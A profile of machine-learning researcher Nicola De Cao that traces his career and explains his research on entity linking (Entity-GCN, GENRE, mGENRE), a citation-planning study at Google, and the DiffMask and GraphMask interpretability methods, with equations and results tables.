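# Nicola De Cao: Research Career from Amsterdam and Edinburgh to Google

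## Training, employers and collaborators

Nicola De Cao is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works on natural language processing. De Cao's doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam was about entities, the people, places, organisations and other distinct things that texts refer to. De Cao studied how neural networks can find entities in text and use information about them, and how people can inspect and correct what a network has stored about them. The papers from that research, which appeared between 2019 and 2022, include GENRE, a system that identifies an entity by writing out its name, and KnowledgeEditor, a method for changing a single fact inside a trained model.

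### Posts and dates

De Cao did doctoral research at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, supervised by Ivan Titov and Wilker Aziz. The earliest work in the thesis dates from 2018 and was published in 2019. De Cao was also a long-term visitor at the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics and belonged to the language-processing groups of both universities. Amsterdam alone awarded the doctorate, although Underline's *Nicola De Cao*, an undated biography on a site that hosts recorded conference talks, lists both universities for it. The entry in Amsterdam's register of graduates, Universiteit van Amsterdam's *N. De Cao, 1994*, dates the award to 14 May 2024 and names the same two supervisors.

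De Cao did three internships in industry. In the acknowledgements of the thesis, *Entity Centric Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2024), De Cao thanks Alex Klementiev for hosting the internship at Amazon Research in Berlin and describes it as a first experience of research outside a university. Klementiev had also been in Titov's group, whose page, *Lab*, lists both as past members.

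Fabio Petroni and Sebastian Riedel hosted De Cao as an intern at the London office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR). This internship shaped the thesis more than the others did, and De Cao writes that much of the work would not have been possible without the two hosts. Their joint papers with De Cao began to appear in 2020, so the collaboration started no later than that year. The third internship was at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open machine-learning models and software. Underline does not list its date or host.

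De Cao moved to Google before completing the doctorate. The Underline biography describes De Cao as an "incoming Research Scientist at Google AI" in London and refers to the doctoral years as past. By 6 December 2023, five months before the defence in Amsterdam, De Cao was listed in the credits of *Gemini* (Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023), the first technical report on Google's Gemini models. A paper of April 2024 gives De Cao's affiliation as Google DeepMind, and Titov's group page still listed De Cao there in June 2026.

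### The thesis

The Dutch research council NWO, the SAP Innovation Center Network (part of the German software company SAP) and FAIR funded the research. The members of the examining committee were Maarten de Rijke, Raquel Fernández and Ekaterina Shutova of Amsterdam, Thomas Hofmann of ETH Zürich, Jonathan Berant of Tel Aviv University, and Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington, who had co-written one of the papers in the thesis.

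De Cao argues that language-processing systems perform better in many useful applications when they receive extra information about entities.

An *entity* is a distinct thing listed in a *knowledge base*, which is an organised store of facts about such things. Wikidata is a knowledge base, and much of this work also treats Wikipedia as one, with roughly one article per entity. De Cao concedes that computer science has no single formal definition of an entity, and points to Wikidata's rules on what deserves an entry as an implicit one. Those rules allow abstract classes, so the car is an entity, as is the Tesla Model S, which is linked to it by the relation "instance of". London is also an entity, but the population of the United Kingdom is normally an attribute, a number attached to an entity.

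A *mention* is a stretch of text that refers to an entity. "President Obama" in one newspaper story and "Mr Obama" in another are two mentions of the same entity, which has a single entry in Wikidata. *Entity linking* is the task of finding mentions in a text and matching each to its entry.

A *language model* is a neural network trained on text to predict missing or following words. The term here includes BERT, which fills in gaps in a sentence, and BART, which restores damaged text. The model's *parameters*, or weights, are the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Any facts the model has learned are spread across these numbers, so a person cannot look up a single entry and correct it.

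A *graph neural network* works on a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges, and updates each node using information from the nodes connected to it. In the general scheme that De Cao describes, each layer first recomputes the features of every edge from the nodes at its ends, then the features of every node from its edges, and finally a set of features for the whole graph. With several layers, information can travel along several edges.

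De Cao's opening example shows why entities might matter to a machine. A user asks "In what country is Thorildsplan park located?", and no single document has the answer. A system can tag the mention of the park, link it to the knowledge base and retrieve another document that mentions the park and places it in Stockholm. The system can then follow the mention of Stockholm, also an entity, to a second document about the capital of Sweden. The hypothesis is that breaking the task into steps that a model can learn makes the system more accurate and easier for people to understand. De Cao puts "reasoning" in quotation marks when describing this process. The models use no formal reasoning technique, but their inputs and components encourage them to learn a process of several steps.

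The thesis has three research questions that follow from one another. The first is how a model can use entities to understand text. De Cao, Aziz and Titov answered it with Entity-GCN, a graph neural network over the entity mentions in a set of documents. The mentions were already annotated in the test data, so Entity-GCN did not have to find them, as a real system would.

De Cao's second research question was how to find entities, and his Facebook internship influenced this work. He developed GENRE with Gautier Izacard, Riedel and Petroni, and a larger team that also included Zettlemoyer and Ledell Wu extended it to more than 100 languages. He again worked with his two supervisors on a third paper, which presented a much faster way of linking all the mentions in a passage in parallel.

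The success of the second project raised the third question of how people can interpret and control the information about entities that a model stores. De Cao attributes most of the gains to the model's ability to recall entity names memorised in training. But an outsider cannot tell whether such a model's answer comes from reasoning or memory, and cannot easily add, remove or change a particular memory. Michael Schlichtkrull, a former member of Titov's group whom De Cao credits as both collaborator and mentor, joined De Cao, Aziz and Titov on DiffMask, a method for seeing which parts of a network a decision depends on. KnowledgeEditor, by De Cao, Aziz and Titov, addressed control.

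Titov and Aziz thus co-wrote four of the six papers on which the thesis rests, and Petroni and Riedel the other two. The thesis also lists eight papers by De Cao that it does not include. Two are on probability. De Cao wrote one with both supervisors, on networks that model complicated distributions, and the other with Aziz, on a distribution over points on a sphere. Most of the others extend the thesis's themes with different collaborators. Schlichtkrull led work adapting the masking method to graph networks, and Leon Schmid and Dieuwke Hupkes worked with De Cao and Titov on small interventions in language models. Martin Josifoski led GenIE, which generates structured facts from text. De Cao also worked with Petroni's group on KILT, a benchmark for language tasks that depend on outside knowledge.

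### Work at Google

De Cao's published record since the move is short and collaborative. The largest item by far is the report on Gemini, a family of models that handle text, images, audio and video. *Gemini* lists De Cao among several hundred "Core Contributors", defined as people with significant impact throughout the project. It names the areas that leads worked on, such as data or instruction tuning, but gives none for core contributors, and it prints the names within each rank in random order. The listing is good evidence that De Cao contributed substantially, but it doesn't show what the contribution was.

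In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), Constanza Fierro, Reinald Kim Amplayo, De Cao and four others studied whether a language model cites its sources more accurately if it plans its answer first. Fierro, then an intern at Google from the University of Copenhagen, and Amplayo are joint first authors, and De Cao is listed fourth.

The setting resembles a search engine that answers in prose. The model receives a query together with the most relevant passages that a retrieval system has found, and must write an answer of several sentences, each with a reference to the passage that supports it. Fierro and colleagues had the model write a *blueprint* before the answer. A blueprint is a list of questions, one for each sentence to come, and it fixes both the content of the answer and its order. Where *q* is the query, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ the passages, *B* the blueprint and *S*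 the answer, the model learns the probability

*p*(*B*; *S* | *q*, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ),

so that it produces plan and answer in one pass, with the plan first.

The team built two versions. In the *abstractive* version, the model generates the questions itself. In the *extractive* version, each passage comes with five questions generated from it by another model, and the model learns to copy suitable ones into its plan. Copying should leave less room for invention, and it ties each question to its source passage. It also requires more computation, because the other model has to generate questions for every passage.

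No dataset contained such plans, so the team generated the training data automatically. For the abstractive version, two question generators proposed ten questions for each sentence of a reference answer and ten more for the whole answer. For each sentence, the team kept the question that shared the most words with it. For the citations, a classifier judged which passage most strongly entailed each sentence.

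The main test used AQuAMuSe, a dataset with real search queries, web passages and reference answers from Wikipedia. Fierro and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on 6,599 examples, with and without plans, and tested it on 849. AutoAIS, their automatic measure of citation quality, is the share of cited sentences that the cited passages entail, according to a classifier. People also checked the citations in 50 test cases. ROUGE-L, in the first column below, measures overlap with the reference answer.

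| Model with citations | ROUGE-L | AutoAIS (%) | Fully supported, human check (%) | Not supported, human check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 63.72 | 72.64 | 46.91 | 46.91 |
| Abstractive plan | 63.49 | 74.16 | 49.41 | 43.64 |
| Extractive plan | 72.98 | 74.35 | 58.28 | 36.90 |

Planning raises the automatic score by less than two points. The extractive plan has a clearer advantage in the human evaluation, which deserves more weight despite its small sample because the automatic measure uses a classifier trained on the same kind of data as the one that supplied the training set's citations. Human judges also scored the systems much lower than the automatic measure did, finding more than a third of the cited sentences unsupported even in the best system. The extractive model reused fewer long runs of words from the passages than the others did, so copying does not explain its advantage.

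In the extractive design, every question comes from a known passage, so the model could in principle leave out explicit citations and a reader could trace each sentence through its question. When the team tried this, AutoAIS fell from 74.35 with citations in the answer to 63.79 without them.

Fierro and colleagues then tested the abstractive model, without further training, on ALCE, a benchmark of three question-answering datasets. They compared it with prompted versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and of two open models with 13 billion parameters, LLaMA and Vicuna. In a human check of 100 answers, 88% of the planning model's cited sentences were judged fully supported, against 77% for the basic ChatGPT system and 44% for Vicuna. But the planning model averaged only 17.3 on correctness, while the ChatGPT systems scored between 23.2 and 27.2. Fierro and colleagues attributed this gap to the planning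 model's lack of training on the new datasets, since the other systems had at least seen a few worked examples. The model's ability to cite accurately carried over to new kinds of question better than its ability to answer them, although its citations were also poor on the dataset whose answers are lists of entities, scoring 10.8 on the benchmark's scale.

The subject is related to the thesis's third question. A citation lets a reader check a sentence against a document, but even a correct citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the passage it cites. DiffMask is a method for finding what produced a decision inside the network.

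Nicola De Cao's page on NLPExplorer, an index of language-processing papers, also lists a 2024 workshop paper on using a neural network to translate ancient Egyptian from hieroglyphs, whose co-authors include Angelo Colonna and Alessandro Lenci. No public statement by De Cao on AI safety, risk or governance has surfaced. Underline lists eight recordings under De Cao's name, all presenting technical papers.

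## Graph networks and entity linking

De Cao worked on graphs of molecules before graphs of text. In *MolGAN*, De Cao and Kipf (2018) presented a network that generates small molecules as graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Thomas Kipf had earlier helped develop the graph convolutional network, a kind of graph neural network that De Cao later used for text.

MolGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces graphs, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. It is also trained with reinforcement learning to produce molecules with chosen chemical properties. Unlike earlier methods, it doesn't have to put the atoms in order or match each generated graph against a reference. On QM9, a database of small molecules, close to 100% of MolGAN's outputs were valid compounds. However, the network was prone to mode collapse,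 where a generator keeps producing the same few outputs, so the valid compounds were not necessarily varied.

MolGAN outputs a graph. Entity-GCN, De Cao's next graph model, uses simple rules to build a graph from a set of documents, then passes information along the graph's edges to choose an answer.

### Entity-GCN

De Cao, Aziz and Titov introduced Entity-GCN in *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018). They tested it on WikiHop, a dataset of 51,318 questions that Welbl and colleagues had made from Wikipedia articles and Wikidata facts. Each question has a subject, a relation and a missing object, as in (Thorildsplan, country, ?). For each question, the model receives about 20 candidate answers and 14 documents on average. Some of the documents are irrelevant, and the model has no access to Wikidata.

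In the Thorildsplan example, the first document connects the park with Stockholm and the second connects Stockholm with Sweden. Entity-GCN first creates a node for every mention of the question's subject or of a candidate answer. It finds most mentions by matching names exactly. A separate *coreference* program, which works out which expressions refer to the same thing, adds others, such as pronouns.

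Under this rule Stockholm gets a node only if it is one of the candidates. The part of the candidate list that De Cao prints contains only countries, but he treats Stockholm as a node when he discusses the example in the thesis. A later comparison of graph models for WikiHop, *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning* (2022), defines the graph as also including "reasoning entities", which are neither in the question nor among the candidates.

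Four types of edge connect the nodes:

- Same-document edges join mentions that occur in one document, such as Thorildsplan and Stockholm in the first.
- Matching-name edges join identical names, such as "Stockholm" in the first document and "Stockholm" in the second.
- Coreference edges join mentions that the coreference program assigns to the same entity.
- Complement edges join every remaining pair, so that no part of the graph is cut off.

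Each node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the mention in its context. The vectors come from ELMo, a language model that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. De Cao, Aziz and Titov left ELMo's parameters unchanged, so they could compute these vectors once and store them. A small trained network then combines each mention's vector with a vector for the question.

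Next, the nodes exchange messages. If *h*ᵢ is the current vector of node *i* and *N*ᵢ is the set of its neighbours, the message to node *i* is

*u*ᵢ = *f*ₛ(*h*ᵢ) + (1/|*N*ᵢ|) Σⱼ Σᵣ *f*ᵣ(*h*ⱼ),

where *j* runs over the neighbours and *r* over the types of edge that join *j* to *i*. Each edge type has its own learned transformation *f*ᵣ, so a message from a mention in the same document has a different effect from one sent by a mention with the same name. The network then computes a gate *a*ᵢ, with values between 0 and 1, from *u*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ, and updates the node:

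new *h*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ ⊙ tanh(*u*ᵢ) + (1 − *a*ᵢ) ⊙ *h*ᵢ,

where ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element. A gate near 0 preserves what the node already holds.

Entity-GCN repeats this update three times, just enough for information about Thorildsplan to reach Sweden in the example. The first round takes it to the Stockholm node in the same document, the second takes it across the matching-name edge to the other Stockholm node, and the third takes it to Sweden. A complement edge also joins Thorildsplan directly to Sweden, but it gives no evidence of how the two are related.

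Finally, the network scores every node against the question. A candidate may have several mentions, and the best-scoring one counts:

*p*(*c* | *q*, *C*, *S*) ∝ exp( max *f*ₒ(*q*, *h*ᵢ) ),

where *q* is the question, *C* the candidates, *S* the documents, and the maximum is over the mentions *i* of candidate *c*.

### What the graph contributed

Entity-GCN answered 67.6% of WikiHop's test questions correctly, and combining the predictions of five copies raised this to 71.2%. Human readers scored 74.1%. The best earlier system, Weaver, which joins all the documents into one long text, scored 65.3%, and a graph model developed at the same time as Entity-GCN scored 65.4%. BiDAF, a standard reading model that Welbl and colleagues had adapted to the task, scored 42.9%. Yu Cao, Meng Fang and Dacheng Tao, who extended Entity-GCN's design in *BAG* (2019), noted that it was the best public model on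 WikiHop in early December 2018. Entity-GCN was also quick to train because the ELMo vectors were computed in advance. It handled 57.8 sets of documents a second on one graphics processor, compared with 12.5 for BiDAF.

To find out where the accuracy came from, De Cao, Aziz and Titov removed parts of the model and tested the rest on the validation questions. They also used a masked version of WikiHop, which replaces each candidate's name with an arbitrary placeholder.

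| Version of Entity-GCN | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| No same-document edges | 62.9 | 65.8 |
| No matching-name edges | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| No coreference edges | 64.8 | – |
| No complement edges | 64.1 | 70.3 |
| All edges of one type | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| Edges predicted by the model | 61.5 | 56.4 |
| No graph network | 62.4 | 63.2 |

Same-document edges matter most, and nearly all of the graph's benefit comes from distinguishing between edge types. Coreference edges help little. On the test set, the version that used them scored 66.4%, lower than the version without them.

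De Cao writes that the best model beats the version without a graph by 6.1 points on normal questions and 8.4 on masked ones, and concludes that WikiHop requires several steps of inference. But those figures compare a combination of five models with a single model. In single models, the graph adds 2.7 points on normal questions and 7.2 on masked ones. The graph adds more when the word vectors are poorer. With GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, the graph network raised accuracy from 51.2% to 59.2%. A good language model therefore already provided much of the graph's benefit.

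Some of the errors came from the dataset. For Erik Penser's birthplace, Entity-GCN assigned 97% probability to Eslöv, the town named in the document, but the official answer was Scania, the county that contains it.

In his thesis's conclusion, De Cao lists as the study's main limits the assumptions that the model receives the documents needed for the answer and that it receives the list of entities in them. The stored vectors also took up 10 to 20 times as much space as the text.

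### The prediction about transformers

De Cao also predicts in the conclusion that systems for reasoning over many documents will mostly use efficient transformers instead of graphs. A transformer, the architecture behind BERT and BART, compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. The computation grows with the square of the text's length, so WikiHop's sets of documents were too long for ordinary transformers. Efficient versions limit these comparisons and can process all the documents at once.

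The predicted change was well under way when the thesis appeared in 2024, and on WikiHop it had already happened. Longformer (2020) scored 81.9% on the test set, BigBird (2020) 82.3% and RealFormer (2021) 84.4%. The best graph-network system in De Cao's comparison, by Tang and colleagues (2020), reached 78.3% with several models combined.

The transformers had far more pre-training than ELMo, so their higher scores are not evidence that reading everything at once is a better way to reason. All three beat the human readers, but De Cao doubts that this reflects better reading, since the documents do not always contain the answer, and suggests that the models had memorised facts in pre-training. A fair test would compare the same pre-trained model with and without a graph. De Cao's comparison does not do this for the large transformers, though the graph helped less with ELMo than with GloVe,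 which is consistent with the prediction.

De Cao allows that entities may help in choosing which documents to read. The evidence on this is mixed. Asai and colleagues (2020) found documents by following Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which connect entities. Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained a system to search by comparing vectors, and it did better on HotpotQA, a later dataset with questions in ordinary language.

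### GENRE: linking by writing the name

Entity-GCN needed a ready-made list of entities, which led De Cao to entity linking. Most systems at the time used a *bi-encoder*, in which one network turns the mention and its context into a vector and another does the same for each entity's title and description. The system picks the entity whose vector has the largest dot product with the text's vector. It can compute the entity vectors in advance, which makes searching fast.

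In *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020) identified several drawbacks of this design. It compares the text and the entity only through a single dot product, which can miss finer connections between them. Storing a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of Wikipedia's roughly six million pages takes about 24 GB. Training has to use a sample of wrong answers, because comparing each text with every entity takes too much computation. The system also cannot represent a new entity without a description.

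Their alternative, GENRE, treats linking as a kind of translation. It is a version of BART that the team trained further to read a text with a marked mention and write the title of the matching Wikipedia article. It works by *autoregressive generation*, producing one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. If *x* is the text and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens in the name of entity *e*, then

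score(*e* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*).

Every token of the name can thus depend on every token of the text.

Without constraints, BART could write a title that doesn't exist. GENRE prevents this with a *prefix tree*, which stores all the valid names by their opening tokens. If the only names were "English language", "English literature" and "France", then after "English" the tree would allow only "language" or "literature". The tree for all of Wikipedia takes about 600 MB. GENRE searches it by *beam search*, which keeps only the most probable partial names at each step, usually ten. The search time depends on how many partial names are kept and on the length of the names, which average six tokens, but not on the number of entities.

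An example in the thesis's appendix shows the system at work. In the passage, Superman leaves Earth and appoints someone to take over as guardian of Metropolis, which is the marked mention. GENRE's five best answers were:

| Wikipedia title | Score |
|---|---|
| Metropolis (comics) | −0.09 |
| Themyscira (DC Comics) | −1.09 |
| Metropolis (disambiguation) | −1.27 |
| Superman (comic book) | −1.51 |
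| Superman (Earth-Two) | −1.52 |

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, which GENRE divides by the title's length to avoid penalizing long titles. A score of −0.09 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.91 per token, and −1.09 to about 0.34. The correct title scores well above the runner-up, another fictional place from the same publisher's comics. The runner-up shares no word with the mention, so the model must have used the context.

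In this example the mention is already marked. For complete entity linking, GENRE must also find the mentions, so it copies the whole text and inserts links as it goes. Outside a mention, it can only copy the next token or open a mention. Inside a mention, it can keep copying or close the mention, after which it must write a name from the prefix tree.

### How well GENRE worked

GENRE averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 88.8 on six standard datasets with mentions already marked, compared with 88.0 for the best earlier system. On the full task of finding and linking mentions, it averaged 58.2 across eight datasets, compared with 56.4. It did poorly on two of the eight, which also require links for pronouns and common nouns.

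GENRE's largest improvement was in document retrieval. The eleven datasets in the KILT benchmark cover tasks such as fact-checking and question answering, and all draw on the same copy of Wikipedia. GENRE had to name the article that held the evidence. It averaged 69.7 on R-precision, compared with 56.0 for the next-best system, which used the bi-encoder BLINK. R-precision is the share of relevant pages among the top R results, where R is the total number of relevant pages.

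Much of that lead came from training data. Unlike the BLINK system, GENRE was trained on KILT's own tasks. When De Cao and colleagues restricted GENRE to BLINK's training data, its average fell to 43.8. It still beat BLINK on the three datasets for linking marked mentions, the task that this data trains models to do.

The team trained one version of GENRE to write names and another to write arbitrary ID numbers. Comparing them on one of those datasets shows more clearly why generating names helps.

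| Mention and entity name | BLINK (%) | GENRE, names (%) | GENRE, numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97.8 | 96.6 | 76.0 |
| Partly the same | 70.7 | 86.9 | 63.8 |
| No overlap | 49.4 | 59.9 | 55.0 |
| All | 81.0 | 88.8 | 68.5 |

GENRE has an advantage only in harder cases, where the mention isn't simply the entity's name, and that advantage depends on names that carry meaning. The numbered version still scored 55% without any overlap, which suggests that the model also memorises a good deal. GENRE could also link to new entities using only their names. In a small test on 50 articles from 2020, later than its training data, it correctly linked all 19 mentions that matched the title and 14 of the other 31.

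GENRE needs 2.1 GB of storage. BLINK needs 30.1 GB, and two other systems that search by vector, RAG and DPR, need 40.4 GB and 70.9 GB. These are about 14, 19 and 34 times as much, so the paper's figure of twentyfold is a fair average. In the introduction and conclusion of his thesis, De Cao instead puts the saving at "up to 15 times", although the chapter on GENRE repeats the figure of twenty. He doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure fits the comparison with BLINK but is too low as an upper limit.

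### More languages and more speed

The multilingual version, mGENRE, covers 105 languages and links to about 20 million Wikidata entries. An entry may have names in many languages, and mGENRE can add up their probabilities to score the entry. In one of De Cao's examples, a German text mentions "GPS", and the Spanish, Italian, Catalan and German names all contribute to the same entry's score.

mGENRE identified the correct entity in 93.8% of validation examples, which were Wikipedia links like its training data. An alias table, which looks up the entity a name usually refers to, was correct in 86.5%. mGENRE was more accurate than the table in every language except Haitian Creole. On news articles in nine languages, mGENRE scored 90.6%, compared with 89.4% for a strong bi-encoder. The bi-encoder was more accurate on entities with only one to nine training examples.

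Combining an entity's names across languages helps most with an unfamiliar language. De Cao's team trained versions of the model on nine languages and tested them on seven others. Accuracy was 65.9% when the model combined names and 41.6% when each entity had a single fixed name.

Speed was a greater problem, because GENRE has to copy out an entire text to link a few names in it. The parallel version reads the document once with Longformer and uses small classifiers to find the mentions. A much smaller network then writes the names for all the mentions at once. The parallel version was more than 70 times faster than GENRE, processing 8.69 texts a second against 0.12, and its F1 score on a standard set of news stories was 85.5, up from GENRE's 83.7.

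That result relies on a short list of possible entities for each mention. When the model chose from the whole knowledge base, its score fell to 49.4. Its training data included only 1,537 of about 500,000 entity names, and De Cao writes that the team lacked the resources for the extensive pre-training that GENRE had received.

### The limits of names

In the conclusion of his thesis, De Cao makes two criticisms of the approach. First, beam search is slow, and the parallel version only partly solves this because its tests were small. Second, the labels are fixed. A bi-encoder adjusts its entity vectors during training, but GENRE has to use the names Wikipedia's editors have chosen, and many document collections have no unique, descriptive titles.

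Later researchers kept the generative approach but changed what the model generates. GenIE generates facts whose subject, relation and object must all exist in the knowledge base. The Differentiable Search Index (2022) groups similar documents and gives each document an identifier based on its group, but it was tested on at most 320,000 documents. SEAL (2022) accepts any phrase from a document as that document's identifier. On KILT, it beat GENRE on HotpotQA (58.8 to 51.3) and Natural Questions (63.2 to 60.3) but did worse on fact-checking (81.5 to 83.6).

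Two systems from 2022 beat GENRE's average of 88.8 at linking mentions that are already marked. ExtEnD, which scored 89.5, takes the candidates' names as input and selects one instead of generating it. CM3, which scored 89.8, generates names as GENRE does and was trained on web pages that include all of Wikipedia. De Cao's comparisons end with these systems, when generation was still competitive. He considers learning the identifiers together with the retriever an open problem, and suggests that reinforcement learning could do it for now, though inefficiently.

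## Explaining a model's decisions with learned masks

Entity-GCN and GENRE return an answer without showing which parts of the text led to it. *Post-hoc interpretation* means explaining the decisions of a model that is already trained. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model computed. De Cao distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to people. Human judgements can't determine whether an explanation is faithful, because the faults researchers want to find are usually cases where a model doesn't behave as a person would.

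### Erasure and hindsight bias

Many methods score each input word by importance. Some take the scores from the network's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the vectors of the others. Others use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. A low score from either method doesn't guarantee that the network didn't use the word. *Erasure* defines importance more clearly. A word matters if removing it changes the prediction, and the explanation is the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction.

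Finding that set takes a lot of computation, since a sentence of 25 words has more than 33 million subsets. Removing one word at a time takes less computation but can miss important words. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", deleting either word alone may not change the model's decision.

Erasure also suffers from *hindsight bias*, which a faster search would not fix. De Cao's example is a question about where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers used a facility at San Jose State and stayed at the San Jose Marriott, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. An exact search deletes everything, including the question, except the answer, "Stanford University". The model still returns those two words when given nothing else, but this doesn't show that it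 ignored everything else when it had the full text. The passage names two teams and four places, so the model presumably needed the question to choose among them.

### How DiffMask works

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, presented DiffMask, which trains small classifiers to predict what a model can do without. The model itself stays fixed. The method has four steps:

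1. The model processes the full text. DiffMask records its output *y* and its *hidden states*, the vectors that the network computes for each token at each layer.
2. At every layer up to a chosen one, a small classifier takes the hidden states and outputs a gate for each token, 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it. A single 0 from any of these layers removes the token. The gates together form the *mask*.
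3. A learned vector *b*, the *baseline*, replaces each removed token. If *x*ᵢ is the token's vector and *z*ᵢ its gate, the new vector is *z*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + (1 − *z*ᵢ)*b*. The team chose a learned baseline because a vector of zeros might itself carry information for the network.
4. The model processes the altered text and produces a new output *ŷ*. If *ŷ* is close to *y*, the removed tokens count as unnecessary.

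Training looks for the classifiers and the baseline that remove as much as possible while holding the output nearly constant:

minimise Σₓ Σᵢ **1**[*z*ᵢ ≠ 0], subject to *D*(*y* ‖ *ŷ*) ≤ *m* for every text *x*.

The double sum counts the tokens that remain, *D* measures how far the two outputs differ, and *m* is the tolerance. Since solving this directly is generally infeasible, the team turned the limit into a penalty:

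max over *λ* ≥ 0, min over *φ* and *b*, of Σₓ [ Σᵢ **1**[*z*ᵢ ≠ 0] + *λ*(*D*(*y* ‖ *ŷ*) − *m*) ],

where *φ* stands for the classifiers' parameters. The weight *λ* rises while the outputs differ by more than *m* and falls once they are within it.

A gate that can only be 0 or 1 creates a difficulty. Training by gradients depends on how a small change in a parameter would alter the result, and a small change usually leaves such a gate where it was. DiffMask therefore draws its gates at random from the *Hard Concrete distribution*. With the settings in the thesis, a gate is

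*s* = σ((log *u* − log(1 − *u*) + *γ*)/0.2), *z* = max(0, 1.2*s* − 0.2),

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1, *γ* comes from the classifier, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every *s* below one sixth gives a gate of exactly zero. Larger values change smoothly with *γ*, so they supply gradients. The exact zeros matter because even a gate of 0.01 could leak information about the token. After training, a token's importance score is the probability that its gate is not zero.

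DiffMask guards against hindsight bias by training one set of classifiers on many examples, which the team calls *amortisation*. A search on a single text can exploit quirks of that text, such as the fact that keeping only the answer's words is enough to reproduce the answer. A classifier has to learn a rule that works across thousands of texts, using only the hidden states available at its layer. If those states do not yet distinguish the Broncos' university from the Panthers' hotel, the classifier can't safely remove either, so DiffMask can also show at which layer the distinction appears. This protection is probably weaker near the top of the network, where the hidden states already contain most of the answer and a classifier could learn to keep little else.

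### Tests on digits and on BERT

A direct test of faithfulness requires a task with a known correct explanation. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a list of up to ten digits contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. The network was right more than 99% of the time. Its first layer combines each digit with the question, and a recurrent layer then processes the digits in order. The first layer's outputs for 8s and 1s were completely separate from those for other digits, so this layer filters the list and the recurrent layer must do the counting. A correct explanation of the first layer's outputs therefore gives equal weight to every 8 and every 1, and none to the other digits.

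Exact erasure kept a single 8. On a measure where 0 is perfect agreement with the correct explanation, exact erasure scored 0.27, as did integrated gradients, a standard gradient method. Two methods that add noise to the input scored 0.18 and 0.24, and DiffMask scored 0.00. DiffMask kept the whole list when its classifiers had only the raw digits, before the network had compared them with the question.

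The team then studied a 12-layer BERT model that rates the sentiment of sentences. Removing 46.3% of the tokens raised its F1 score slightly, from 37.9% to 38.3%, and replacing 67.6% of the hidden states raised it to 38.9%. The importance scores varied little across five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.05 for tokens and 0.03 for hidden states. The masks tended to keep adjectives and nouns, while pronouns and punctuation could be removed. BERT also adds a special marker at each end of the text. These markers were unnecessary as inputs, but their hidden states were the most important of all. The team suggested that BERT uses the closing marker's position to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

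When the team trained the masks on one sentence at a time, DiffMask removed every hidden state at every layer, because it had learned a baseline for that sentence that reproduced the right output without them. This is an extreme form of hindsight bias and good evidence that amortisation is essential.

For question answering, the team used a 24-layer BERT. In the Broncos example, DiffMask on average kept the words of the question, the references to practising in both sentences, and the names of the possible answers. It removed the Santa Clara Marriott only between layers 13 and 16. Across the validation set, the classifiers at higher layers removed more than 95% of the tokens, and the model still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. When BERT's answer was wrong, DiffMask kept the tokens of the correct answer about 60% of the time, which may mean that the correct answer was still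 a candidate late in the computation.

These findings suggest that BERT narrows down the options gradually. But nobody has a correct explanation of BERT to compare them with, and De Cao acknowledges that only the digit task measured faithfulness directly. De Cao also reports that training is unstable, partly because the best solution is a saddle point (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others), which gradient methods handle poorly.

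### Masks for graphs and single neurons

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, applied the same idea to graph neural networks. Their method, GraphMask, uses a classifier to predict, for each edge at each layer, whether a learned baseline can replace the edge's message. The classifier uses only the message and the states of the two nodes, so it has no access to later layers or the final answer.

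In the team's artificial test, a model had to decide whether a graph had more edges of one colour than of another. A correct explanation keeps every edge of those two colours and removes the rest.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
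| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Erasure search has high precision but low recall, which indicates hindsight bias. The few edges it keeps are relevant, but it discards most of the others that the network used.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues then analysed the version of Entity-GCN with GloVe vectors. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Just over half of the retained edges were in the bottom layer. When masks were fitted to each example instead, 0.4% of the retained edges were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top one. The team removed whole layers to see which result was right. Accuracy fell by 26% without the bottom layer and by 7% without the top one, which favours GraphMask's amortised masks. Tests like this on a real model can therefore provide some evidence about faithfulness even when the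 full explanation is unknown.

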